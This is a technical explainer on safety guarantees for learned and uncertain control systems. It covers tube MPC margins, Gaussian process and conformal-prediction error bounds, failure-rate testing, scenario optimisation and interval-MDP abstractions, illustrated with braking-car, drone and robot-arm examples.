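*System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) compares two common versions. Constraint-tightening MPC starts each plan from the measured state and lets the tube grow, so the vehicle's planned limits would be 1 m, 0.9 m, 0.85 m and so on. The other version uses the full-sized tube throughout, which gives a limit of 0.8 m at every step. Both require the plan to end in a region where feedback alone can keep the system within its limits. Without that condition, a plan could be safe for ten steps but leave the vehicle about to run off the road.

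The tube can be much wider than the disturbance from a single step. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) applies the method to a self-balancing two-wheeled robot with a disturbance of up to 0.075 V on its motor input. At each step, feedback shrinks the margin to 81.5% of its previous size, and a new disturbance adds to it. The margin grows to 1.8 times its initial size after two steps and approaches 5.4 times that size over a long plan.

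### The price of a margin

Larger disturbances and weaker feedback quickly use up the available space:

| Largest push per step | Share of deviation left by feedback | Margin | Room left from 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 50% | 0.2 m | 0.8 m |
| 0.1 m | 80% | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 0.3 m | 50% | 0.6 m | 0.4 m |
| 0.5 m | 50% | 1.0 m | none, except the exact centre |
| 0.3 m | 80% | 1.5 m | no possible plan |

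In the last case, the controller finds no plan, even if pushes of 0.3 m are rare and almost never come from the same side several times in a row. It then needs another safe response, such as stopping.

The braking car must apply its safety margin on every journey, even when the road is dry. At 20 m/s, it must start braking 40.8 m before the obstacle to allow for a friction coefficient of 0.5, so on a dry road it stops 11.7 m short. To allow for ice with a coefficient of 0.1, it would need 204 m at the same speed, or it could slow to 8.9 m/s (32 km/h), from which it can stop within 40.8 m even on ice.

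Designers can shrink these margins by choosing the feedback well. *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening* (2022) searches in advance for the feedback that needs the smallest margins, which lets the controller find a plan from more starting states. But no choice of feedback helps if the assumed disturbance is far larger than the real one. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the difficulty of obtaining tight bounds limits how well robust control performs in practice.

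If the assumed disturbance is too small, the guarantee fails. In the example, a single push of 0.3 m could take the vehicle beyond its 0.2 m margin. For a learned model, w includes the model's own error, so someone has to bound that error at every state and action the controller may use. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) derives a bound that grows with the size of the control input. It uses the bound for the largest input in the operating range as the radius of W, so the margin is sized for that input even if the controller uses small inputs most of the time.

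### A bound from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for an unknown function f, such as the braking car's correction to its predicted deceleration. (Here μ is the predicted mean, not friction.) To turn these into a margin, engineers need a factor β for which

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x)

holds at every x simultaneously, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The usual two standard deviations are not enough, because they describe one point at a time and assume that f is a random draw from the model.

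Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, review formulas for β that treat f as fixed and only the measurement noise as random. When the model's assumed noise variance λ is at most 1, one of them is

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

The factor depends on four things:

- B is an upper limit on the size and roughness of f. Mathematicians measure these together with the RKHS norm (for "reproducing kernel Hilbert space"), which is large for functions that vary faster than the Gaussian process expects.
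- R describes how large the measurement noise can be.
- K is the matrix of similarities between the measured inputs, so the determinant grows with the number and spread of the measurements.
- δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails somewhere.

In the earlier example, the Gaussian process had one measurement at 10 m/s, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². If B is 2 and δ is 1%, β comes to 5.7:

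| Speed | σ | 2σ | βσ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.10 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² |
| 15 m/s | 0.80 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² | 4.6 m/s² |
| 20 m/s | 0.99 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |

On a dry road, the car's physical model predicts a deceleration of 6.9 m/s². At 20 m/s, the lower bound on deceleration is only about 1.2 m/s², and a car that slowed at this rate throughout would need about 170 m to stop. A single stop from low speed justifies almost no confidence about braking at high speed, but more measurements would reduce σ and make the bound useful.

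Many engineers avoid such wide margins by setting β to a fixed number. Fiedler and colleagues found values of 2, 3 and 4 in published versions of SafeOpt, a method that tunes a machine by trying new settings on it. SafeOpt tries a setting only if the lower limit μ − βσ is above a safety threshold, so its safety depends mainly on β.

To test β = 2, the researchers generated 100 artificial functions and 10,000 noisy datasets for each. On average, a function left the stated range at one or more points in 2,727 of its 10,000 datasets, though this number varied widely between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, and it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. When they computed β from a valid formula with δ set to 1%, no run tried an unsafe setting. But for that comparison they supplied the function's true norm, which they knew because they had constructed the function.

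### The unknown smoothness constant

An engineer working with a real machine does not know B. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) state that nobody can at present derive it from ordinary engineering knowledge. A mass or a maximum speed has a physical meaning, but the RKHS norm depends on the chosen similarity function as well as on the machine. According to *PACSBO* (2024), a guess that is too high may make the controller too cautious, while one that is too low may lead it to try something unsafe. The survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* describes the problem as largely unsolved and says it is unclear how to verify B from data.

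Fiedler and colleagues propose replacing the norm with a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast f can change, and assuming a hard limit on the noise. Suppose the correction to the car's deceleration changes by at most 0.1 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed, and each measurement is wrong by at most 0.2 m/s². Given the reading of −0.2 m/s² at 10 m/s, the correction at 20 m/s must lie within 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.2 m/s² of that reading. The deceleration at 20 m/s is therefore at least 5.5 m/s², which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 37 m instead of 170 m.

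The margin is smaller because the assumption is stronger, and someone still has to justify the 0.1. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving this value from physics or a detailed simulation, and leave engineers to judge case by case whether that is possible. Estimating it by experiment is circular if the experiments have to be safe, because ensuring their safety would already require the value.

Another option is to treat f as a random draw from the Gaussian process. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019) and *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) derive bounds this way that need less prior knowledge and have constants that are easier to interpret. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) covers the case where the model's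 settings, such as the length scale ℓ, are unknown. It computes a region that probably contains the right settings, so engineers need not supply a range beforehand. When f is treated as random, the stated probability is an average over all the functions that are plausible under the model. As with the drone of unknown mass, a good average does not guarantee safety for an unusual machine. The survey of Gaussian processes therefore recommends bounds for a fixed f where safety has to hold for the particular system.

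Some researchers try to estimate the norm from data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates it and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) continues this line of work. Such estimates still need assumptions, because a finite set of measurements can't rule out a narrow spike in the function between two of them.

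None of these bounds covers a missing variable. On the wet road, the error of about 2 m/s² at 10 m/s is well outside even the wider range of ±0.6 m/s².

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction bounds a model's error without any smoothness constant. It works with any model, including a neural network, because it only looks at how large the model's errors were on data the model had not seen. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the procedure, here applied to the braking car's stopping distance:

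1. Engineers divide their recorded stops into a training set and a calibration set.
2. They fit the model to the training set only.
3. For each of the K calibration stops, they compute a score, such as the actual stopping distance minus the predicted one.
4. They sort the scores and take the one in position p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
5. They add this score to every new prediction.

With 99 calibration stops and δ = 10%, p is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 3 m, the controller plans for a stopping distance of 32.1 m instead of 29.1 m, and the car will stop within that distance at least 90% of the time.

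To prove this, we rank the next stop's score among those of the 99 calibration stops. If nothing distinguishes the new stop from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This condition is called exchangeability, and it means that shuffling the order of the stops would not change their joint probability. Independent stops from the same distribution satisfy it, but summer stops followed by a winter one do not.

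If p is larger than K, the procedure gives an infinite margin, because the data contain too few errors to support the requested confidence. A finite margin requires

K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ

which is 9 stops for 90% coverage and 999 for 99.9%.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. An engineer has only one set, and its coverage may be higher or lower. According to the survey, this coverage follows a beta distribution when scores vary continuously. With 99 stops, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, so a particular car could easily have 86% or 94% coverage. With 999 stops, it falls to about 1 point.

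The guarantee also averages over situations, so a 90% margin may cover nearly every dry stop and hardly any wet ones. The calibrated ensemble has the same weakness. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) points out that the standard method adds the same margin everywhere, although a model's error usually varies with the state and action. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) likewise makes a claim only about the average over trajectories, not about any particular scene.

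### Twenty steps at once

A planner needs a stronger guarantee, because every step of its prediction must be right. Suppose it predicts 20 steps ahead, and all 20 predictions must stay within their margins with 90% probability. The simplest solution is to divide the 10% risk equally, so each step may fail 0.5% of the time. The total risk then can't exceed 20 × 0.5% = 10%, however the failures are related. A finite margin for each step requires at least 0.995/0.005 = 199 calibration points.

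With exactly 199 calibration points, the margin equals the largest calibration error, so it is sensitive to chance. About one calibration set in seven, calculated from the beta distribution, gives a margin that fails more than 1% of the time, which is more than twice the intended rate.

Dividing the risk also makes the margins larger than necessary. A pedestrian who strays from the predicted path at step 5 will probably still be off it at step 6, so the failures overlap and the true total is below 10%. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), an early combination of the method with MPC, notes that this may make the controller too cautious. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that scores each whole trajectory by its largest error at any step. A 90%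 guarantee then needs only 9 calibration trajectories. If the resulting margin is 0.8 m and the car must keep 1 m away from a pedestrian, it plans to stay 1.8 m from the pedestrian's predicted position at every step.

A single margin for all steps is too wide at the start, when predictions are most accurate. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) weights the steps differently in its scores, with weights chosen to shrink the margins without losing coverage. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) applies trajectory scores to the robot's own motion. It compares the model's predicted paths with the robot's actual paths, then tightens the limits by the calibrated difference.

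Either way, the guarantee covers only the predicted period. At 20 steps a second, 20 steps cover one second of driving. To extend the step-by-step method to an hour with 99.9% confidence, engineers would have to divide a risk of 0.1% among 72,000 steps, which would take about 72 million calibration points. Whole-trajectory scores would need 999 recorded drives of an hour each, all exchangeable with the next drive. Scenario optimisation, which designs a controller against a finite set of sampled disturbances, also needs more samples as the accepted risk falls.

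### When the controller changes the data

Exchangeability is hard to satisfy in closed loop because the controller influences what happens next. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a car and a pedestrian. Engineers record how people cross in front of a slow, cautious car and compute a small margin from the data. With this small margin, the planner drives faster and pedestrians behave differently, so the recordings no longer represent them. New recordings would give a different margin, which would change the driving again.

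Their solution changes the controller in stages. It starts with a margin known to be safe, for example 2 m, and records how pedestrians respond. It then calibrates a new margin q and adds an allowance for how far the planned change in driving could alter the pedestrians' paths:

new margin = q + sensitivity × largest change in the car's actions

If the acceleration changes by at most 0.4 m/s² at any step, and each 1 m/s² of change can shift a pedestrian's path by at most 0.5 m, then the path can shift by at most 0.2 m. With q at 1.2 m, the new margin is 1.4 m. The car then drives with this margin, and the process repeats.

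Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that each stage is safe with the required probability, provided that the starting margin is safe and the sensitivity is a true upper limit. Each stage also has a small chance of drawing unrepresentative recordings. With a 10% risk of collision and a 5% chance of unrepresentative recordings, their formula gives a minimum of 150 runs per stage. They tested the method in simulations of a car with a pedestrian and of a quadcopter. On a real street, engineers would have to establish an upper limit on how strongly pedestrians react to a car, which is about as hard to know as the RKHS norm.

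Other methods make different assumptions about the shift. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives more weight to calibration data that resemble what the new controller will encounter. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) extends safety and stability guarantees from one version of a controller to the next by bounding the worst shift between them. *When Environments Shift* (2026) deals with changes the controller doesn't cause, such as denser traffic or poorer visibility. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the margin during operation when errors are larger than expected, but its usual guarantee applies to the long-run average, not to any particular moment.

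### *Pixels to Proofs*

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, June 2026) combines conformal prediction with tube MPC for robots whose only input is camera images. Its method, SLS², makes the safe set, the model error and the tube part of a latent world model.

The encoder reduces each image to five numbers for a simple arm and twelve for two harder tasks. These numbers and their change since the previous image make up the latent state s. A small neural network f predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action u. During training, it predicts five steps in a row, each from its own previous output, so that it learns to limit accumulated errors.

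Next, the researchers measure the prediction error e on calibration data. Errors are usually larger in some directions than in others, so they fit a matrix Σ that describes the typical shape and give each error the score

r = eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e

Split conformal prediction then finds a threshold q that the score r should stay below with the required probability. The errors with r ≤ q form an ellipsoid, which replaces the set W in tube MPC. For a plan of T steps with a total risk of δ, each step gets a risk of δ/T.

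System level synthesis chooses the planned path and the feedback together. It uses matrices that describe how an error at one step would affect every later state and action, so it can compute the tube while it optimises the plan. The planner also keeps the tube where the model has data, inside a second ellipsoid that contains about 90% of the calibration states.

Safety limits such as "keep the gripper below 9 cm" have no obvious meaning in a latent state. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on images that the simulator had labelled safe or unsafe. They then raised its threshold until it detected the required share of unsafe calibration images. The planner requires the whole tube to stay on the safe side of this threshold.

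By the theorem, all latent states and actions stay inside the tube throughout the plan with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof combines the two older ideas. Conformal prediction provides ellipsoids that contain all T errors with that probability, and the feedback keeps the state in the tube whenever the errors stay within those ellipsoids.

Nath and colleagues tested SLS² on three simulated tasks. In the first, a gripper holding a cube had to stay low on the way to its target. In the second, two arms carried a rope over an obstacle, and in the third, a two-joint arm had to avoid a range of joint angles. The version without tubes in this table has the same safety limits and the same restriction to familiar states:

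| Task | Planner | Stayed safe | Reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | SLS² | 94.29% | 97.14% | 94.29% |
| Cube | Limits without tubes | 30.56% | 86.11% | 27.78% |
| Cube | No safety limits | 0% | 82.86% | 0% |
| Rope | SLS² | 100% | 88.57% | 88.57% |
| Rope | Limits without tubes | 69.44% | 91.67% | 61.11% |
| Rope | No safety limits | 54.29% | 100% | 54.29% |
| Two-joint arm | SLS² | 100% | 100% | 100% |
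| Two-joint arm | Limits without tubes | 100% | 97.22% | 97.22% |
| Two-joint arm | No safety limits | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The tubes made the largest difference in the cube task, where the model tends to lift the cube. A plan that keeps the predicted gripper height just below the limit leaves no room for prediction errors. In the rope task, the tubes prevented all collisions, but the arms reached the goal slightly less often, as is usual when a margin is added. The tubes made little difference on the two-joint arm, where a safety filter based on approximate reachability also scored 100%. That filter never kept the cube task safe and scored only 37.14% on the rope task.

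### What the theorem assumes

Nath and colleagues took their calibration data from the same expert demonstrations they used to train the models. They argue that this preserves exchangeability because the demonstrations resemble what happens during planning. But the planner chooses its own actions, and in the cube task it is meant to change the usual behaviour. The search may also select plans with unusually large errors, as Tian and colleagues found with other latent models. Keeping the tube near familiar states reduces this risk but doesn't restore exchangeability, since familiar states can still occur with unfamiliar actions or in different proportions. The paper describes the calibration data as held out. If any of those transitions had also been used to train the model, their errors would be too small, which would make the ellipsoid too small as well.

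The planner computes the tubes from linearised dynamics, replacing the neural network with its slope along the planned path. This is accurate only for small deviations. For example, the slope of x² at x = 1 turns a deviation of 0.2 into 0.4, but the true change is 0.44. The theorem assumes that the feedback controls the real deviations correctly despite the network's curvature, and that the error ellipsoids along the planned path contain those along the real one. Nath and colleagues used one fixed ellipsoid shape for the cube and rope, which meets the second condition but not the first. To save time, the planner also runs only one round of optimisation per step, so a plan may not meet its own tightened limits exactly.

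The safety classifier is a separate source of error, because the theorem covers only the tube in the latent space. If the classifier misses some unsafe states, a tube can lie entirely within the region it labels safe and still contain a collision. Calibration limits the share of unsafe images it misses, but only for images like those the researchers generated. The encoder can also cause errors by dropping a detail that separates a safe scene from an unsafe one, which no classifier threshold can recover.

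The guaranteed probability is modest even if every assumption holds. In the conformal calibration, Nath and colleagues set the failure level to 10% for the cube and the two-joint arm and 40% for the rope. If these levels apply to a whole plan, the theorem guarantees that the rope stays in its tube at least 60% of the time. If they apply to each step, the risks over a ten-step plan add up to 100% for the cube and 400% for the rope, so the theorem guarantees nothing for either task. A ten-step cube plan covers half a second at the rate of the recorded demonstrations, which last up to 100 steps. Even at a risk of 1% per step, the risks over a full 100-step task would add up to 100%. The robots did far better than these figures, so the trials provide most of the evidence that the method works.

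The paper reports only 35 attempts per task, so the measured rates are imprecise. The 94.29% for the cube corresponds to 33 successes, which is compatible with a true rate between about 81% and 99%. The gap between 94.29% and 27.78% is much too large to be chance, although 27.78% matches 10 successes in 36 attempts, not 35. For the rope, 35 attempts without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of about 8%.

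Nath and colleagues also stretched a real rope with two robot arms, but used a planner without tubes, so the safety method has been tested only in simulation. The simulator can pause while the planner computes. On a powerful desktop graphics card, SLS² took 0.36 seconds per step for the cube and 0.65 seconds for the rope, while the demonstrations for both tasks ran at 20 steps a second.

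## Calculating the probability that the controller fails

The 35 rope trials without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate as high as about 8%. To show that the rate is much lower, engineers can run many more tests or calculate the risk from a model. Either way, they have to consider the whole closed loop, so one run includes the controller's random numbers and delays as well as the gusts, the road surface and the starting position. A run fails if, for example, the car hits something, and the failure probability p is the long-run share of runs that fail.

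### Counting failures in repeated runs

If runs are independent, the chance that n runs in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 2,995 this is

0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.04996

A controller that fails on at least 0.1% of runs would pass this test less than 5% of the time. If engineers see no failures, they can state with 95% confidence that the failure probability p is below 0.1%.

As a rule of thumb, showing that the probability of failure is below p takes 3/p runs without a failure, so a limit of one in a million requires about three million runs. The CARLA scenarios mentioned earlier lasted 13 minutes on average. At that rate, one computer would need 27 days for 2,995 runs and 74 years for three million.

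The 95% is the probability that the test rejects a controller that fails on 0.1% of runs, not the probability that a controller that passes is more reliable than that. If a company tests 20 controllers that each fail on 0.1% of runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. If engineers find a failure and change the software, they have a new controller and must start counting runs again. They can instead plan a test that allows one failure, but it needs about 4,740 runs to support the same claim.

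Sometimes engineers want to estimate p itself, for instance to compare two controllers. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured failure rate is likely to be from p:

P(error > a) ≤ 2 exp(−2na²)

For an error of at most 1 percentage point with 99% confidence, n is about 26,500. The inequality holds for every value of p, so it requires more runs than necessary when failures are rare. After 2,995 runs without a failure, its one-sided version gives an upper bound on p of 2.2% at 95% confidence, while the direct calculation gives 0.1%.

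### Correlated tests and unfaithful simulators

Suppose a team reaches 3,000 runs by repeating 30 scenarios 100 times each. If the controller and simulator are deterministic, the repeats add no information, and success in all 30 scenarios only shows that p is below 9.5%. Random variation within each scenario helps, but less than new scenarios would. If the outcomes of two repeats have a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 runs give about as much information as 3,000/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or 275, independent runs. Tests that share a track and a set of tyres are similarly correlated. Accidental variation in the simulator also makes repeats differ, but it doesn't test the controller on new kinds of road.

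The runs must also resemble real operation. Suppose the braking car crashes when the friction coefficient is 0.5, as it is on 2% of real journeys, but the simulator always uses 0.7. The car then passes every simulated test but crashes on 2% of real journeys. In general, the real failure rate can exceed the simulated one by up to the share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong outcomes. More simulated runs do not reduce this gap. Engineers have to measure it on real journeys, and they would need thousands to show that it is below 0.1%.

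### Making rare failures more common

Rare-event methods reduce the number of runs needed by concentrating on conditions that are likely to cause failure. In importance sampling, engineers sample dangerous conditions more often than they occur in operation, then correct the estimated failure probability for this.

Suppose a drone crashes if a gust from the left exceeds four standard deviations, which happens on about one run in 32,000. To estimate this rate with a standard error of 10% of its value, engineers would need about 3.2 million ordinary runs. Instead, they can draw gusts from a normal distribution centred on four standard deviations, so that half the runs end in a crash. They then count each crash as a fraction of a crash, equal to the gust's true probability density divided by the density they drew it from. For a gust of z standard deviations, this fraction is exp(8 − 4z), so a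 crash at z = 4.5 counts as 0.000045 crashes. This method gives the same accuracy with about 450 runs.

But if equally strong gusts from the right also cause a crash, those 450 runs will almost certainly include none of them. The estimate will be half the true rate, and engineers will not be able to tell this from the calculated standard error. Importance sampling therefore works only if they, or a search program, have found all the main ways the controller fails.

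Splitting needs less knowledge of how failures happen. Engineers define stages on the way to a crash, such as coming within 5 m of a wall, then 3 m, then 1 m. When a run reaches a stage, they save its state and start several new runs from there. If one run in ten gets from each stage to the next, and a crash is the fifth stage, then p is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. With 1,000 runs per stage, 5,000 in all, the standard error is about 21% of p if the stages are independent. Ordinary testing would take 2.2 million runs to match that. Splitting works only if something random happens after the saved state, because otherwise every copy follows the same path.

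Both methods still rely on the simulator, and they depend especially on how well it represents extreme conditions, where real data are scarcest.

### Chance constraints

Testing measures a finished controller, but designers can also include a limit on risk in the design problem. Such a limit is called a chance constraint:

P(f(x, δ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

Here x is the design, for example a list of planned steering angles, and δ is whatever the designer doesn't know, such as the wind. A positive f means the car breaks a limit, and ε is the accepted probability of that.

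Chance constraints are hard to handle directly, partly because they are usually non-convex even when the constraint is convex for each disturbance (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2019). A set of designs is convex if everything between any two permitted designs is also permitted. Suppose three winds are equally likely, and the safe steering angles are 0–2° in one, 1–6° in another and 5–8° in the last. Each range is convex, but if the car must be safe in at least two of the three winds, the permitted angles are 1–2° and 5–6°, with a gap between them. An optimiser that finds the best angle on one side of the gap may miss a better one on the other side.

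The scenario approach avoids this difficulty. The designer draws N random values of δ, called scenarios, and finds the best design that meets the constraint in all of them. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a sufficient number of scenarios:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

The design has d adjustable quantities. With probability at least 1 − β, it breaks the constraint for at most a share ε of possible disturbances. This guarantee can fail, with probability at most β, if the designer happens to draw an unrepresentative set of scenarios.

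| Accepted risk ε | β | Adjustable quantities d | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 953 |
| 5% | 10⁻¹² | 10 | 1,506 |
| 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 4,764 |
| 5% | 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 4,553 |

Making β much smaller adds relatively few scenarios because β appears inside a logarithm. The formula simplifies a more exact condition, which requires only 643 scenarios for the first row. When d is 1, the exact condition becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, the same calculation as for a test without failures. Each further adjustable quantity gives the optimiser more freedom to fit the design to the particular scenarios used, so the condition requires more scenarios.

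Campi and colleagues illustrate the method with a controller that cancels measured noise in a system with four uncertain parameters. They drew 5,206 versions of the system and chose the two controller settings that gave the smallest worst-case output variance across them. That worst-case variance was 1.16, so it is nearly certain that the variance stays at or below 1.16 for at least 99% of possible systems. A controller designed only for the most typical system cancels the noise perfectly in that system. For another system in the permitted range, the paper's formulas give a variance of about 2.1 with that controller and about 0.1 with the one chosen using the 5,206 versions.

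The 99% is a probability under the distribution from which the designer drew the scenarios. Campi and colleagues allow the designer to weight cases in this distribution by importance instead of by how often they occur. The theorem still holds, but ε is then not a failure rate.

### When the problem is not convex

The 2009 theorem requires no structure other than convexity, but many control problems aren't convex, including the choice between passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The theorem also doesn't cover training a neural network. Even if it did, the formula would require 40 million scenarios at ε = 5% for a network with a million adjustable quantities.

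Later work replaced the fixed formula with a limit that the designer calculates after solving the problem. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the theory to non-convex problems in this way. The limit depends on the size of the smallest group of scenarios that would have produced the same design by itself. If that group contains 3 of 953 scenarios, the limit on the risk is 2.6% with β = 10⁻⁶. The limit is 4.0% for 10 scenarios and 17% for 100.

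*Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) describes two remaining difficulties. Finding the smallest group may mean removing scenarios one at a time and re-solving a hard problem each time. In a general non-convex problem, every scenario could also matter, so the designer can't know in advance how many will be enough.

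Gallo and colleagues solve both for problems in which the uncertainty only shifts the limits. Suppose gusts lower a drone's maximum planned altitude and raise its minimum. Then only two scenarios matter, the one with the lowest ceiling and the one with the highest floor, however complicated the choice of route between them. With ten such limits, at most ten scenarios matter, and the original formula again gives 953. The guarantee covers any plan that meets all the sampled limits, so the optimiser doesn't have to find the best one. They say problems of this type include MPC for linear systems with additive disturbances. They tested the method on a different problem, deciding which power stations to switch on, using real data on Spanish electricity demand.

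Designers can also use the same scenarios, without separate test data, to check a property they did not design for. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) gives the example of a controller designed to be stable, whose designer later asks how often it is stable with a certain margin. The designer counts the scenarios in which the margin is too small and adds the number that determined the design. If 3 of 953 scenarios determined the design and the margin is too small in 7 others, the total is 10 and the risk is at most 4.0%.

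All these results assume that the scenarios are independent draws from the distribution the controller will face. In predictive control, as *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) explains, each scenario is a whole sequence of disturbances over the planning period. The guarantee then applies to one plan, so a 5% limit gives little information about the risk over a journey with thousands of plans.

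### Dividing the state space into regions

An interval Markov decision process can cover a whole mission, including the controller's response to whatever happens on the way. It has a finite list of states, the actions available in each, and a range for the probability that an action leads from one state to another. To build one for a physical system, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, proceed as follows:

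1. They divide all combinations of position and speed into regions, each of which becomes one state.
2. They give each action a target point. An action is available in a region only if the controller could reach the target in one step from anywhere in that region, if there were no noise.
3. They add recorded samples of the noise to the target and count how many land in each region.
4. They turn each count into a range that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence.
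5. They work backwards from the goal to find the best action in each state, assuming the least favourable probabilities within the ranges.

The target points stop errors from building up. Wherever the drone is within a region, the controller steers it towards the same point, so where it lands depends only on the noise. If the guaranteed probability of success is too low, the program draws more noise samples, which narrows the ranges, and tries again.

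Hoeffding's inequality is one way to calculate the ranges, and Badings and colleagues use it for the upper ends in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*. If 700 of 1,000 samples land in a region, the true probability is at most 0.748 with 99% confidence. All the ranges have to be right at once, so each needs much higher confidence. In one example with 158,125 regions, an overall confidence of 95% required an error probability of 7.86 × 10⁻⁹ for each range. At that level, the upper end for 700 of 1,000 samples rises only from 0.748 to 0.797.

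A model with three states shows how the ranges affect the choice of action. A drone is waiting in front of an obstacle, and the other two states are "goal" and "crash". At each step it can try a narrow gap or a detour, and if it gets nowhere it tries again:

| Action | Goal | Crash | Still waiting | Success, middle values | Success, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap | 0.60–0.80 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.10–0.30 | 87.5% | 80.0% |
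| Detour | 0.45–0.55 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.36–0.48 | 86.2% | 83.3% |

Because the drone keeps trying until it arrives or crashes, its chance of success is goal/(goal + crash). In the worst case for the gap, this is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15), or 80%. A controller that treated the middle values as exact would choose the gap, but one that allows for the ranges takes the detour, where its information is better and it can guarantee a success probability of at least 83.3%.

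### A drone, a satellite and a building

Badings and colleagues applied the method to a simulated drone with six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. The drone had to reach a goal among obstacles within 64 steps, in turbulence that did not follow a normal distribution. They divided the state space into 25,515 regions, which gave a model with 9 to 24 million transitions, depending on the number of noise samples. With 3,200 samples or more, the method guaranteed a success probability of at least 75%. Each calculation took one to eight minutes, after about a minute of preparation. The drone took a short, narrow route in weak turbulence and a longer, safer one in strong turbulence. AIhub's *Developing safe controllers for autonomous systems under uncertainty* (2022) notes that the strength of the wind varies from day to day, so the best route varies too.

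The guarantee can be well below the actual success rate. In another test, a satellite had to dock with a second one while avoiding a third. The method guaranteed a success probability of at least 56%, but the satellite succeeded in 74% of simulated runs.

Noise samples alone do not protect against a wrong parameter. In *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Badings and colleagues tested this with the drone of unknown mass, which had to reach a certain position within 12 steps without going too fast. When they designed controllers for a mass of 1 kg and ignored the uncertainty, 6% of them did worse than guaranteed at the extreme masses, but none did when the design allowed for the whole range of masses. Allowing for that uncertainty required larger models with wider ranges. In the largest test on a building's heating, it raised the number of transitions from 52 to 82 million and the running time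 from five to eight minutes.

The number of regions is the main obstacle to using these methods on larger systems. With 10 divisions per variable, two variables give 100 regions, six give a million and twelve give a trillion. The drone's 25,515 regions correspond to only five or six divisions per variable. Halving the width of every region would multiply their number by 64, to 1.6 million, and the number of transitions can grow much faster than that. The satellite model had 339 million transitions with 3,200 noise samples and 560 million with 20,000, when the computer ran out of its 64 GB of memory. Badings and colleagues solved that case by merging regions with similar chances of success, which weakens the guarantee slightly.

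Engineers can sometimes split a system into parts. A heating model of five rooms and five radiators has ten variables, too many to divide directly. Badings and colleagues analysed one room at a time and treated the heat from neighbouring rooms as an unknown disturbance within limits. The amount of computation then grew only in proportion to the number of rooms. Without the split, analysing even two rooms took more memory than the computer had. Splitting works better for rooms, which affect each other weakly, than for the position and speed of a single vehicle.

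The published examples also use linear equations of motion and noise whose distribution never changes. Badings and colleagues suggest treating the difference between a nonlinear system and its linear approximation as another bounded disturbance, but this would require finding a bound on that difference.

### Functions that fall on average

A certificate puts an upper bound on the probability of failure without dividing the state space. It is a function B(x) that gives each state a danger score. The score is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average does not rise from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then no higher than the score of the starting state.

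To see why, suppose the score starts at 0.02 and each run stops if it becomes unsafe. If more than 2% of runs became unsafe, their scores of at least 1 would bring the average above 0.02, and the rule does not allow the average to rise. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a supermartingale, and control engineers call the function a stochastic barrier certificate.

Wind that never stops makes this rule hard to satisfy, because a vehicle at the exact centre of its path can only get further away. A common remedy is to let the average score rise by up to a small amount c at each step. The risk over T steps is then at most B(x) + cT, where B(x) is the score of the starting state x.

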